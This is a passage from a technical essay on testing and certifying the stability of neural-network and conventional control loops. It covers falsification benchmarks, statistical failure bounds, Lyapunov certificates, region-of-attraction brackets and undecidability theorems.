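The best public comparison of these tools is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for testing and verifying control systems. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One benchmark is a neural controller that levitates a magnet at a reference height, which changes during the run. Whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it has to come back within two seconds and stay close for one second. "Close" means within 0.005 plus 3% of the reference height, or 0.005 plus 4% in an easier version. The search varies the reference signal instead of the starting state, but the task is otherwise much the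 same.

The table's results come from Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, except those for FReaK. FReaK last took part in 2025, so its results come from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. All tools had to use a reference signal with three constant segments. The means include only successful trials.

| Tool | How it chooses runs | 3% tolerance: trials with a failure (mean runs) | 4% tolerance: trials with a failure (mean runs) |
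|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Independent draws | 10 of 10 (277) | No result |
| ARIsTEO | Fits a simpler model, searches that | 10 of 10 (129) | 4 of 10 (358) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing, partly hand-written score | 10 of 10 (53) | 1 of 10 (305) |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the requirement | 10 of 10 (127) | 5 of 10 (809) |
| GLLMPro | Large language model | 10 of 10 (158) | 10 of 10 (170) |
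| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 of 10 (76) | 0 of 10 |
| FReaK (2025) | Fits a linear model, solves for its worst run | 10 of 10 (37) | 10 of 10 (534) |

At 3%, every guided tool needed fewer runs than random sampling, and Ψ-TaLiRo always found a failure. At 4%, with the same controller, Ψ-TaLiRo never found one, while GLLMPro found one every time. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to share its 1,500 runs among all the benchmark's requirements. An engineer using only Ψ-TaLiRo would have run ten searches without finding a failure in a controller that fails.

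The steam condenser benchmark is more worrying. Its controller is a recurrent neural network that has to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. In the category where teams choose the shape of the input signals, FReaK found a failure in all ten trials in 2025, after 45 runs on average, and no other tool found any. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that did found a failure. Someone reading only the 2026 table might conclude that the controller was fine. FReaK may have searched a kind of signal that the other tools never tried, but an engineer whose own search finds no failure can't rule out having missed such signals either.

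A more sophisticated search isn't always better than random sampling. The language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested did best on 14 of the 21 requirements they tried, and for one requirement on the magnet it found a failure with its first simulation in all ten trials. But with a limit of 100 runs, it found the failure at 3% tolerance in one trial out of ten, and it found none at 4% or on the steam condenser. In the same category, random sampling found the 3% failure in every trial, after 39 runs on average.

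### Checking a hit

A negative score means that one simulation failed one test. Before blaming the policy, people should repeat the run in a separate program, starting from exactly the same numbers. The competition organisers do this for submitted failures where their checker supports the benchmark, and some are not confirmed. One tool had kept the throttle just below a forbidden 61.2 degrees, but rounding in the results file changed the value to 61.2. Other failures were not confirmed because the tool FalCAuN had checked the signals only at separate moments, and the requirement held in between. In 2025 the checker also rejected several failures of the magnet controller that manual inspection then confirmed, and the organisers didn't have time to find out why.

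If the plant is a differential equation, the next thing to check is integration error. Explicit Euler made the frictionless oscillator look unstable earlier, and it can do the same to a loop that converges. With a little friction, $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1 - 0.02\,x_2$, every trajectory decays, and over 100 time units the distance from the goal falls by about 63%. Explicit Euler makes the distance grow whenever the step is longer than 0.02. With a step of 0.05 it grows about 4.5-fold over the same period, so every run looks like a failure. A short enough step fixes this, but the policy's update interval should stay fixed, because a policy that acts more often makes a different closed loop. If the simulator itself is the plant, as in the proofs by Cyranka and colleagues, there is no integration error to remove.

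Slow convergence is easily mistaken for failure. In the scalar loop, a run from 4.99 gets within 0.1 of the goal after 37 steps, but after 20 steps it is still at 4.62 and scores almost as badly as a run from 5.01. Runs can take arbitrarily long near the boundary of a region of attraction, so a longer simulation is always worthwhile, though it may not settle the question. A trajectory of $\dot{x} = -x^3$ from 1 is at 0.03 after 500 time units and needs about 5,000 to reach 0.01. The distinction depends on whether the distance to the goal is still shrinking or the run has begun to repeat itself. If it repeats, interval arithmetic can be used to prove that the simulated cycle exists in the system.

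Simulating from many states near the failing one also helps. If they all fail, the policy fails across a region of states. If only the original state fails, it may lie on a thin boundary between states from which the joint turns left and states from which it turns right. A continuous policy for a rotating joint can't avoid having such a boundary.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that $N$ independent random runs all succeed. If the true failure rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

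$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If none of $N$ independently sampled runs fails, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about $3/N$, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.03% for 10,000. The same rule applies to certificates checked only at random states. Long and colleagues checked their multi-step condition at 10,000 states for the pendulum and a million for the cartpole. If those states were independent draws, then with the same confidence the condition fails at no more than about 0.03% of the states they sampled from for the pendulum, and about three in a million for the cartpole.

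The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. If the real system starts in some region of the state space 100 times as often as the tests did, the failure rate in use could be 100 times the bound, or 3% after 10,000 runs without a failure. The failures might also be concentrated where they do the most harm, such as at high speed.

When a system has many state variables, a serious failing region can fill a tiny fraction of the domain. With six state variables, a failing cube one tenth as wide as the domain in each direction fills $0.1^6$ of it, or one millionth. A test of 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of hitting the cube, and reaching 95% would take about three million runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, that is a little over eight hours. With ten state variables, it would take 30 billion runs and more than nine years.

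A guided search that finds nothing gives no comparable bound, because each run depends on earlier ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. Even a search that finds a failure gives little information about how many others there are. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and don't explore the rest.

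Importance sampling, which draws more samples where failures seem likely and then corrects for this, can estimate small failure rates with fewer runs. A simpler compromise is to use half of the runs for independent random starts and the other half for a guided search. If nothing fails, the random half still gives a bound of $6/N$ on the failure rate.

Failure bounds computed from a statistical model of the score can be wrong. Part-X, a method in Ψ-TaLiRo, fits such models to the simulated scores and uses them to compute 95% bounds on the share of the input space that fails. On one benchmark, a line of five cars that must keep their distance, it found failures in nine of ten trials with free-format signals and in all ten with fixed ones, yet its upper bound on the failing share was zero both times. The true share can't be zero if the score varies continuously around those failures, because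 nearby inputs must fail too. The $3/N$ rule avoids this error because it assumes only that the runs are independent draws.

### Runs that stop too early

Each simulation lasts a finite time, so a run that ends close to the goal could still move away later. Finding no failures therefore shows that the sampled runs got close within the time limit and stayed there until the simulation ended.

Certifying a small region around the goal removes this doubt. If the goal passes the eigenvalue test, a quadratic Lyapunov function usually certifies some sublevel set around it, even when no search can certify the large region. Any run that enters this set converges, so the simulation can stop there. For the policy $u = -0.7x$, the function $x^2$ certifies the states with $|x| \le 1.4$, and a run from 4 enters that set after eight steps. Apart from rounding errors, this proves that 4 belongs to the region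 of attraction. Runs that haven't entered the set by the time limit are undecided, and only these are worth extending.

### From samples to a proof

Such a run also proves something about nearby starts. Suppose that $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, so one step increases the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$. Suppose also that after $k$ steps the run from $x$ is inside the certified set, at a distance $m$ from its edge. Every run that starts within

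$$r = \frac{m}{L^k}$$

of $x$ is then in the certified set after $k$ steps too, so it converges. If such balls cover the whole region, the simulations prove that every state in it converges.

For the scalar loop, $L = 1.2$. After nine steps, every run from $[-4, 4]$ is within 0.36 of the goal, which leaves a margin of at least 1.04, so $r$ is about 0.2 and 20 runs cover the region. For $[-4.99, 4.99]$, the slowest runs need far more steps, and covering the region takes about 2,500 runs. States at 5 and beyond never converge, so no number of runs could cover them.

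The number of starts needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a six-variable loop needed 20 starts along each axis, the grid would have 64 million, and with 2,500 along each axis it would have about $2 \times 10^{20}$. The factor $L^k$ can increase the number even more. With $L = 2$ and 50 steps, each ball's radius is about $10^{15}$ times smaller than the margin. For a neural policy, the easy way to get a valid $L$ is to multiply the norms of the network's weight matrices, but this often gives a value far above the true one. Estimating $L$ from samples gives a smaller value, but then the result isn't a proof.

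Checking a Lyapunov candidate on a grid doesn't involve a power of $L$, because the condition covers only one step. If $V$ drops by $m$ at a grid point, and $L_D$ is a Lipschitz constant for the drop, then $V$ falls everywhere within $m/L_D$ of that point. The check gets harder near the goal, as it did when the verifier split intervals. For the same loop, $x^+ = 0.9x$ with $V = x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, $L_D$ is 0.38, so a grid point at $x$ covers only the states within $x^2/2$ of it. Covering the states from 1 down to 0.01 takes about 100 points, compared with 44 intervals for the verifier. Covering them down to 0.001 takes about 1,000 points, compared with 66 intervals.

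Wu and colleagues refine this idea by dividing the region into boxes and enclosing the plant's next state between two linear functions on each box. The linear functions come from Lipschitz constants, or from tighter bounds where the plant's equations allow them. An exact solver then checks all the states in a box at once, including the network's effect. The method starts with a few large boxes and splits one only when the solver reports a violation that the true loop doesn't have. The boxes have to cover the whole region, which is easy to get wrong in code. Yang and colleagues found that the published program had skipped parts of the region for a six-variable aircraft model, and that the corrected version failed to certify it.

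## How large is the undecided region when both sides are measured?

Every state in a certified set converges, so the set is an inner bound on the region of attraction. The starting state of a failing simulation lies outside the region, so failing simulations give an outer bound. The states in between are undecided. In the few cases where researchers have measured both sides, the gap ranges from a few percent to about half of the volume. Few researchers have measured it for neural controllers.

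For the clipped scalar policy $u = -0.7x$ from earlier, the two bounds meet at $\pm 5$, so there is practically no gap.

### One failing run limits every certificate

If the run from $x_0$ fails, no certified set can contain $x_0$, whatever family $V$ comes from and however good the verifier is. The same goes for every later state $x_k$ of that run, because a run that starts there fails too. For a given candidate $V$, any certified sublevel set $V < \rho$ must therefore satisfy

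$$\rho \le \min_k V(x_k).$$

The minimum of $V$ along a run can be far below $V(x_0)$. Under the other scalar policy, $u = -2.5x$, a run from $x_0 = 3$ passes through 2.6, 2.12, 1.54, 0.85 and 0.023, then moves away from the goal into the permanent wobble. With $V = x^2$, the starting state rules out only intervals that extend beyond 3, while the whole run rules out every interval that extends beyond 0.023.

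Simulations can also help to find $V$. Topcu, Packard and Seiler (2008), in *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming*, used them this way for systems with polynomial equations. The method rests on polynomials that are sums of squares. For example, $x^2 - 4xy + 7y^2$ is never negative because it equals $(x-2y)^2 + 3y^2$, and convex optimisation can search for such decompositions. To prove that $V$ falls wherever $V \le \gamma$, it is enough to find a sum of squares $s(x)$ for which

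$$-\nabla V \cdot f - \epsilon|x|^2 - s(x)\,(\gamma - V(x))$$

is also a sum of squares. Where $V \le \gamma$, the last product is at least zero, so $V$ must fall at a rate of at least $\epsilon|x|^2$.

Searching for $s$ and $V$ together is non-convex because the two unknowns multiply each other. At a single simulated state, however, the requirement that $V$ decrease is a linear inequality in the coefficients of $V$, as in the cutting-plane method. Topcu and colleagues use these necessary conditions to generate candidates for $V$. Once $V$ is fixed, the search for $s$ is convex.

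### A bracket for two flight control laws

The most informative example with both sides measured comes from conventional control laws, not neural ones. Early F/A-18 fighters sometimes fell into an out-of-control oscillation called the falling leaf, and in 2001 the US Navy and Boeing revised the control law to suppress it. Seiler, Balas and Packard compared the two laws in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, using a polynomial model with seven state variables for an aircraft in a steady 60° banked turn. They fixed the shape of an ellipsoid around the steady state and asked how large it could be while staying inside the region of attraction.

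For the inner bound, they looked for a Lyapunov function whose certified set contains the ellipsoid. For the outer bound, they used random simulation:

1. Start a run from a random point on the surface of a large ellipsoid.
2. If the run diverges, reduce the ellipsoid's squared size by 0.5%.
3. Repeat until the budget of 2 million simulations runs out.

Every larger ellipsoid of the same shape contains the last starting state that diverged, so none of them lies inside the region of attraction. The table gives the results as the largest disturbance in angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) that each ellipsoid contains.

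| Control law | Certified, $V$ from linearisation | Certified, best quadratic found | Certified, degree-4 polynomial | Smallest ellipsoid with a diverging start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6° | 16.8° | 31.9° | 35.8° |
| Revised | 4.0° | 27.8° | 45.6° | 49.2° |

Each row describes one fixed control law, so the increase from left to right comes entirely from better Lyapunov functions. An engineer who used only the linearisation would have certified an ellipsoid about 14 times narrower than the smallest one with a known failure, and might have blamed the control law for the gap.

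The revised law's certified ellipsoid is larger than an ellipsoid containing a starting state from which the original law diverges, so the revised law tolerates larger disturbances of this shape. Comparing the two certificates alone could not establish this, because the original law's true region might have been much larger than its certified one.

The remaining gap is larger than it looks in the table because the model has seven variables. The certified ellipsoid for the original law is 89% as wide as the outer one but fills only 45% of its volume. For the revised law, it is 93% as wide and fills 58%.

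Part of the gap may come from the simulations. A diverging start gives a valid outer bound, but a smaller ellipsoid may contain another diverging start that 2 million random runs missed. The search also counted only diverging runs, so it would have missed any that settled into a cycle. The outer ellipsoid limits only ellipsoids of that shape, and the region of attraction itself may extend much further in some directions.

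The model's aerodynamic data cover only angles of attack from −10° to 40°, but the diverging start for the revised law has a disturbance of 44.8°, so that part of the bracket describes the polynomial equations better than the aircraft.

*Quantitative Local Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Packard, Topcu and colleagues, 2009) reports a tighter result for a smaller model of an aircraft's pitching motion. It certifies a ball of starting states with squared radius 15.3 and identifies a starting state at squared radius 16.1 from which the system diverges. When two of the model's parameters can vary, the figures are 7.7 and 7.9. The gap in radius is below 3% in both cases.

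### Fixed systems with a computable boundary

For some systems the exact region of attraction is known, so the outer bound is not in doubt. Packard and colleagues give the family $\dot{x} = -x + (x^\top B x)\,x$, with $B$ positive definite. For $V = x^\top B x$ the rate of change is $2V(V-1)$, so the region is exactly the set where $V < 1$. They show that the sum-of-squares conditions can certify ellipsoids arbitrarily close to the largest one that fits inside this region, so the method itself doesn't force a gap between the certified region and the true one.

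Liu and colleagues measured the verified share of the region on two harder systems, using networks they trained on Zubov's equation. One was the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time. Its trajectories spiral inwards from a closed orbit, so that orbit is the boundary of the region. A parameter $\mu$ controls how stiff its equations are. The other was a model of two connected power generators.

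| System | Verified with a neural $V$ | Verified with a degree-6 polynomial | Time to verify the neural $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 1$ | 95.6% | 94.2% | 16 minutes |
| Van der Pol, $\mu = 3$ | 85.1% | 70.9% | 7 minutes |
| Two generators | 82.5% | 18.5% | 56 minutes |

On the generator model, the polynomial left more than 80% of the region undecided, and a small network certified most of the undecided part. Raising the polynomial's degree did not seem to help. The generators' region extends beyond the box that Liu and colleagues used, so these shares presumably refer to the part inside the box.

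On a system with ten variables, however, a quadratic function certified a larger region than the neural one, because Liu and colleagues had to keep the network small enough to verify.

A good search leaves between 4% and 18% undecided on these systems, which have fixed dynamics, only two variables and a known answer for comparison. None of them contains a neural policy.

### Neural controllers usually have only one bound

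In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest regions for neural controllers. They trained the policy and $V$ together and applied up to three checks: a formal proof with α,β-CROWN, a gradient search for violating states, and simulated runs from random states in the candidate's sublevel set. The proofs show that runs reach a small set around the goal.

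| System | State variables | Mean volume of the region | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | Formal proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | 306 | Formal proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs |

The last two rows are not inner bounds, because nobody has proved that all the states converge. For the 3D quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged, but longer gradient searches often still found violating states.

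No row has an outer bound either, because the simulations started only inside the candidate's sublevel set, where the runs should converge. Failures outside that set would mark the edge of the region of attraction. The cartpole's 306 could therefore be nearly all of its region of attraction or a small part of it.

One of their experiments shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Training first shapes the policy and $V$ roughly, then removes violating states. They stopped after the first stage on the cartpole and the planar quadrotor. All the sampled runs converged, so simulation alone would have revealed no problem with these policies. But the gradient search found violations every time and no formal proof succeeded, so a certificate search would have covered no states.

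With the second stage included, the cartpole passed formal verification in every training run. The second stage also changes the policy's weights, so these proofs don't show that the first-stage policy was stable.

*Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Havens, Keivan and colleagues, 2022) adapts gradient search to study the regions of attraction of large neural policies, including ones that act on camera images. Certification tools struggle with such policies, so this kind of search may provide the only bound available. It can find starting states from which the controller fails, but it can't provide an inner bound on the region of attraction.

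*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, and compares the certified set with the larger set of states where $V$ decreases. The paper takes the difference as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified set. That may well be so, but the larger set does not bound the true region from inside or outside, because runs that start in it can leave and runs that start outside it can converge.

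None of these studies of neural controllers reports both bounds for the same fixed policy, and such measurements seem to be rare in general, although the outer bound is the easier one to obtain. The procedure for the F/A-18 needs only a simulator, and it would work just as well with a neural network in the loop, provided that it also counted runs that cycle or stop in the wrong place as failures.

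### What a growing certified region shows

If the certified region grows while the policy stays fixed, the newly certified states were converging all along and the earlier search had missed them.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained a policy and a function $V$ together and verified that $V$ falls throughout a box. They then froze both networks and verified successive rings around the box, stopping at the first ring that failed or at a preset limit. Finally, they computed the largest sublevel set they could certify in the enlarged box. The table gives mean certified areas over five training runs. The structured network's design keeps $V$ between two fixed multiples of $|x|^2$.

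| System | Form of $V$ | Certified area before | Certified area after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Structured network | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 |
| Path tracking | Structured network | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 |

For the pendulum with the structured network, about five sixths of the final area had no certificate at first. Neither the policy nor $V$ had to change to certify it. The first box was simply too small. (As usual, the proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal.)

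Comparisons between the rows are much weaker because each form of $V$ had its own policy. On path tracking, the structured network had the larger area in the original box, but the quadratic had the larger area after the expansion. Neither ranking shows which policy has the larger region of attraction.

The same caution applies to the main comparison by Li and colleagues, whose regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. They trained new policies, so the ratios reflect both better control and better certification. The largest ratio, for the planar quadrotor, also relies on a region that has passed only a gradient search. The results show that larger regions are possible for these plants, but not whether the earlier policies worked outside their certified sets.

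The pendulum areas need another correction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow angles of up to 30 radians, almost five full turns, and angular velocities of up to 30, in each direction. A single turn at all those velocities has an area of only $2\pi \times 60 \approx 377$, so an area of 821 must count many physical states more than once. The certificate is still valid, as it was for the pendulum that unwinds, but the area is a poor measure of the share of physical states the policy can handle.

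### Dimension, verifier time and motor limits

The undecided share tends to grow with the number of state variables, even when the certificate covers the same fraction of the width in each direction. If the certified set has the same shape as the true region and is 90% as wide, it fills $0.9^n$ of the volume with $n$ variables, which is 81% for two, 53% for six and 28% for twelve. In high dimensions, the certified share of the volume can therefore be small even when the gap is narrow, so the width of the gap is often more useful to an engineer.

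Proofs also take much longer for larger systems. Li and colleagues needed about four seconds for each two-variable system and 21 hours for the cartpole. For the planar quadrotor, they spent 58 hours proving only that trajectories cannot leave one particular sublevel set, which does not show whether they converge. Sum-of-squares methods run into a similar limit. According to Seiler and colleagues, a general polynomial of degree 8 in eight variables leads to a matrix with 495 rows, which was at or near the most solvers could handle at the time. Their degree-4 certificates for the F/A-18 took five and seven hours.

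The verifier's time limit can determine whether a run produces a verified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli stopped each run after 15 minutes and recorded an area of zero if the original box was still unverified. One design for $V$ got a zero in one of its five pendulum runs, which lowers its average but is not evidence that the policy's region of attraction was small.

The effect of motor limits is harder to isolate. When Li and colleagues cut the pendulum's maximum torque from 8.15 times the largest gravitational torque to 1.02 times, the certified area fell by 60%. On path tracking, a 40% cut in the steering limit reduced the area by 40%. A weaker motor may shrink the true region of attraction, or the policy's saturation may make $V$ harder to find and verify. Li and colleagues retrained the policy for each limit and measured no outer bound, so we can't tell these two effects apart from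 their results.

Sometimes the motor limit gives an outer bound, as it does at 5 in the scalar example. Such a bound follows from the plant's equations without any simulations, and it limits every certificate for every policy on that plant. It can still be far from the true boundary for a particular policy, which may fail from states that a better policy could recover from.

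## Can any algorithm always tell a stable policy from an unstable one?

No, stability is undecidable for several broad classes of closed loops, including linear plants with ReLU policies, so no program can always halt with the correct answer for every loop in such a class. But two searches run side by side can settle every loop except those that fail to be stable only because growth and decay exactly balance.

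### A computer inside a clipped linear loop

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, studied the loop

$$x^+ = \text{sat}(Ax),$$

where $A$ is a matrix of rational numbers and sat clips each entry to the range from $-1$ to $1$. They proved that no algorithm can decide from $A$ whether the goal is globally asymptotically stable, meaning asymptotically stable with every state in its region of attraction. The number of state variables is part of the input here. They left open whether the problem is undecidable for some fixed number of variables.

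The difficulty comes from states far from the goal. Near the goal nothing is clipped, so the loop is $x^+ = Ax$ and the eigenvalues of $A$ determine whether it is asymptotically stable there. The theorem holds even when every eigenvalue is zero, in which case all runs that start close enough to the goal reach it exactly within a few steps.

The proof builds a loop that executes a computer program and reaches the goal only if the program halts. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, give a simpler version for maps of the plane that are affine on finitely many pieces and may jump between them:

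1. Take a two-counter machine, a program with a finite number of internal states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or leave both alone, depending on its internal state and on which counters are zero. Such machines can carry out any computation.
2. Encode the machine in a point $(x_1, x_2)$. The whole part of $x_1$ is the internal state. The fractional part of $x_1$ and the value of $x_2$ hold the counters, with any number from $1 - 2^{-w}$ up to $1 - 2^{-(w+1)}$ standing for the count $w$.
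3. To add 1 to a counter, halve its distance from 1. For example, 0.9 stands for 3 and moves to 0.95, which stands for 4. To subtract 1, double the distance. A counter is zero if its number is below 0.5. All of these rules are affine on squares of side one half.
4. Send the halting configuration, and every point outside the encoded region, to the goal.

Every point in the region stands for some configuration of the machine, so all runs reach the goal exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, including ones it would never reach from its proper start. Blondel and colleagues show that whether a machine halts from every configuration is undecidable too. They build a machine that runs a program on a fixed input for a limited number of steps, and restarts it with double the limit whenever the steps run out. If the program halts on that input, the limit eventually becomes large enough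 and the machine halts, whatever configuration it started from, but if the program runs for ever, the machine restarts for ever.

A continuous map can't jump at the edges of the squares, so some points between the squares encode nothing. To handle these points, the 1999 proof adds a flag $z$, a variable that stays at 1 only while the other variables encode a running program. Once the flag drops below 1, its distance from 1 at least doubles at every step. In the slowest case, a flag at 0.9 falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. When the flag reaches 0, the whole state moves to the goal. To write the construction as a single clipped linear map, Blondel and colleagues store every intermediate result in additional state variables. Larger programs need more of them, so the theorem doesn't fix the number of state variables.

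### ReLU policies inherit the problem

Clipping takes two ReLU units:

$$\text{sat}(z) = \max(0, z+1) - \max(0, z-1) - 1.$$

The loop $x^+ = \text{sat}(Ax)$ is therefore the plant $x^+ = u$ with a policy that has one hidden layer and two units per state variable. In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, Korda (2021) uses this identity to prove that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU policies. The plant only sets the next state equal to the input, so the difficulty comes entirely from applying the network repeatedly.

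No algorithm can always decide whether a single run from a given starting state ever reaches a given set. Schilling and Zimmermann show this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) by building ReLU networks in which one pass carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine. The result holds with the same plant, three state variables and six hidden layers.

These theorems also rule out a general stopping rule for a search. No formula can compute from the weights how large a certificate a stable loop might need, because trying every certificate up to that size would then decide stability. Korda draws this conclusion for the sum-of-squares certificates in the same paper. Simulations also lack a general stopping rule. Blondel and colleagues show that for infinitely many $n$, there is a clipped linear loop with $n$ variables in which every run lands exactly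 on the goal, but some run needs more than $2^n$ steps. The same holds with any other computable function in place of $2^n$. If every run of a linear loop without clipping lands on the goal, $n$ steps are always enough.

### Polynomial plants

For smooth systems in continuous time, the question goes back to the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who asked in 1976 whether an algorithm can decide stability for polynomial equations with rational coefficients. Ahmadi (2011), in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, studied a special case. A vector field gives the rate of change at each state, and a cubic homogeneous one contains only terms of degree three. Ahmadi proved that deciding whether the goal of such a system is asymptotically stable is at least strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no algorithm can always decide this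 in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, even if the coefficients are small numbers.

Ahmadi's proof starts from a logic puzzle that asks for true/false values that make exactly one of the three entries in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "$x_1$, not $x_2$, $x_4$" becomes the term $(x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_4 - 1)^2$. The proof adds up one such term for every clause and $x_i^2(1-x_i)^2$ for every variable. The sum is zero somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution. One extra variable turns the sum into a polynomial $V$ whose terms all have degree four, and the system $\dot{x} = -\nabla V(x)$ moves downhill on $V$. If the puzzle has no solution, $V$ is positive away from the goal and is a Lyapunov function. If the puzzle has a solution, $V$ is zero at some state other than the goal. That state is a minimum of $V$, so the gradient is zero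 there and a system that starts there never moves.

Two papers from 2026 answered no to Arnold's question. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved it for plain stability, where runs need only stay near the goal. Korda obtained the proof with AI models, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, then proved the same for asymptotic stability, also with a Lean proof. In a homogeneous system the motion looks the same at every scale, so an asymptotically stable goal attracts every state. Unlike in the clipped linear loops, no algorithm can always decide even whether the goal attracts nearby states. The eigenvalue test doesn't help, because the linear part of these systems is zero.

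| Closed loop | Undecidable question | Number of variables | Cases decided or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise affine, may jump (Blondel and colleagues) | Global asymptotic stability | 2 or more | 1 is open |
| Piecewise affine, continuous (Blondel and colleagues) | Global asymptotic stability | 3 or more | 1 is decidable, 2 is open |
| $x^+ = \text{sat}(Ax)$ (Blondel and colleagues) | Global asymptotic stability | Not fixed | 1 is decidable, and it is open whether any fixed number is undecidable |
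| Homogeneous polynomial, any odd degree from 3 (Shevchenko and colleagues) | Asymptotic stability | Every large enough number | Degree 1 and even degrees are decidable |
| Homogeneous polynomial, some odd degree (Korda) | Plain stability | 5 | 1 and 2 are decidable, 3 and 4 are open |

The polynomial results also apply to plants with neural policies, if only because a policy that always outputs zero is a neural network.

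### What the theorems do not cover

The theorems concern a method that must work for a whole class of loops. They don't show that the question is unanswerable for one trained network on one bounded region with a small ball around the goal removed. An engineer with a single policy needs only one proof, which may be easy to find.

The general problem remains undecidable even if we bound the region and remove a ball around the goal. Every state of $x^+ = \text{sat}(Ax)$ lies in the cube $[-1,1]^n$ after one step, so the undecidable cases already occur in a bounded region. If the eigenvalues of $A$ all have magnitude below 1, a quadratic function certifies that runs starting in some small set around the goal converge to it. Deciding whether every run enters that set is then equivalent to deciding global asymptotic stability.

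Checking a given candidate is much easier. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network is a Lyapunov function on a bounded region. The problem is therefore decidable, and a violating state can be confirmed quickly, but proving that none exists may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Two searches in parallel

For clipped linear loops, a method that Blondel and colleagues credit to Eduardo Sontag can confirm global asymptotic stability whenever it holds. The method checks the eigenvalues of $A$, then computes where the whole cube $[-1,1]^n$ can be after each successive step. It stops when the cube's image lies strictly inside the cube, because from then on nothing is clipped and every run converges. If the loop is not globally asymptotically stable, the method runs forever.

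A similar procedure works for neural loops. Take a continuous loop $g$ and a box $X$ that no run leaves. Suppose the goal passes the eigenvalue test, so a quadratic Lyapunov function certifies a small open set $B$ around it. We want to know whether every run from $X$ enters $B$.

*The certificate search* goes through a list of all polynomials with rational coefficients. In round $N$ it checks each of the first $N$ polynomials on a grid that gets finer with $N$, rounding every bound in the direction that cannot produce a false proof. It halts when it proves that some polynomial falls at every state of $X$ outside $B$. Such a polynomial is bounded on $X$, so no run can stay outside $B$ forever.

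If every run converges, this search must halt:

1. By the converse theorem, there is a continuous Lyapunov function $V$ on $X$.
2. Outside $B$, the drop $V(x) - V(g(x))$ is always at least some $m > 0$, as in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem.
3. Some polynomial $W$ on the list is within $m/4$ of $V$ everywhere on $X$, so $W$ drops by at least $m/2$ at each state outside $B$.
4. Let $L_W$ be a Lipschitz constant for the drop in $W$. Once every state is within $m/(4L_W)$ of a grid point, the check proves a drop of at least $m/4$ everywhere.

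The loop doesn't have to be stable by a wide margin, because continuity guarantees a positive $m$. But $m$ is unknown in advance, so the length of the search can't be predicted.

*The failure search* looks for a set outside $B$ that runs can't leave. It divides $X$ into small cells and discards those that touch $B$. Then it discards every cell from which the next state might lie outside the remaining cells, and repeats this until nothing changes. If any cells remain, every run that starts in them never reaches $B$. If none remain, the search starts again with smaller cells.

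This search needs a margin to guarantee that it halts. Suppose a closed set $F$ lies a positive distance from $B$, and a run starting in $F$ stays in $F$ even if a disturbance of size up to $\delta$ pushes the state at every step. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the loop and $w$ the diameter of a cell. The cells that touch $F$ extend at most $w$ beyond it, so their next states lie within $Lw$ of the next states from $F$. The error in bounding each cell's image adds at most another $Lw$. Once $2Lw < \delta$ and $w$ is less than the distance from $F$ to $B$, the search never discards the cells that touch $F$, and it halts.

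The two searches, run in parallel, settle every loop in which all runs converge and every loop that fails with some margin $\delta > 0$. Both searches run forever on a loop if some run fails but an arbitrarily small disturbance could end any such failure.

### Loops that neither search settles

Consider one state variable and the loop

$$x^+ = x - 0.1\,x\,\big((x^2-1)^2 + \mu\big)$$

on the interval $[-1.5, 1.5]$, where $\mu$ is a small constant. Its eigenvalue at the goal is about 0.9.

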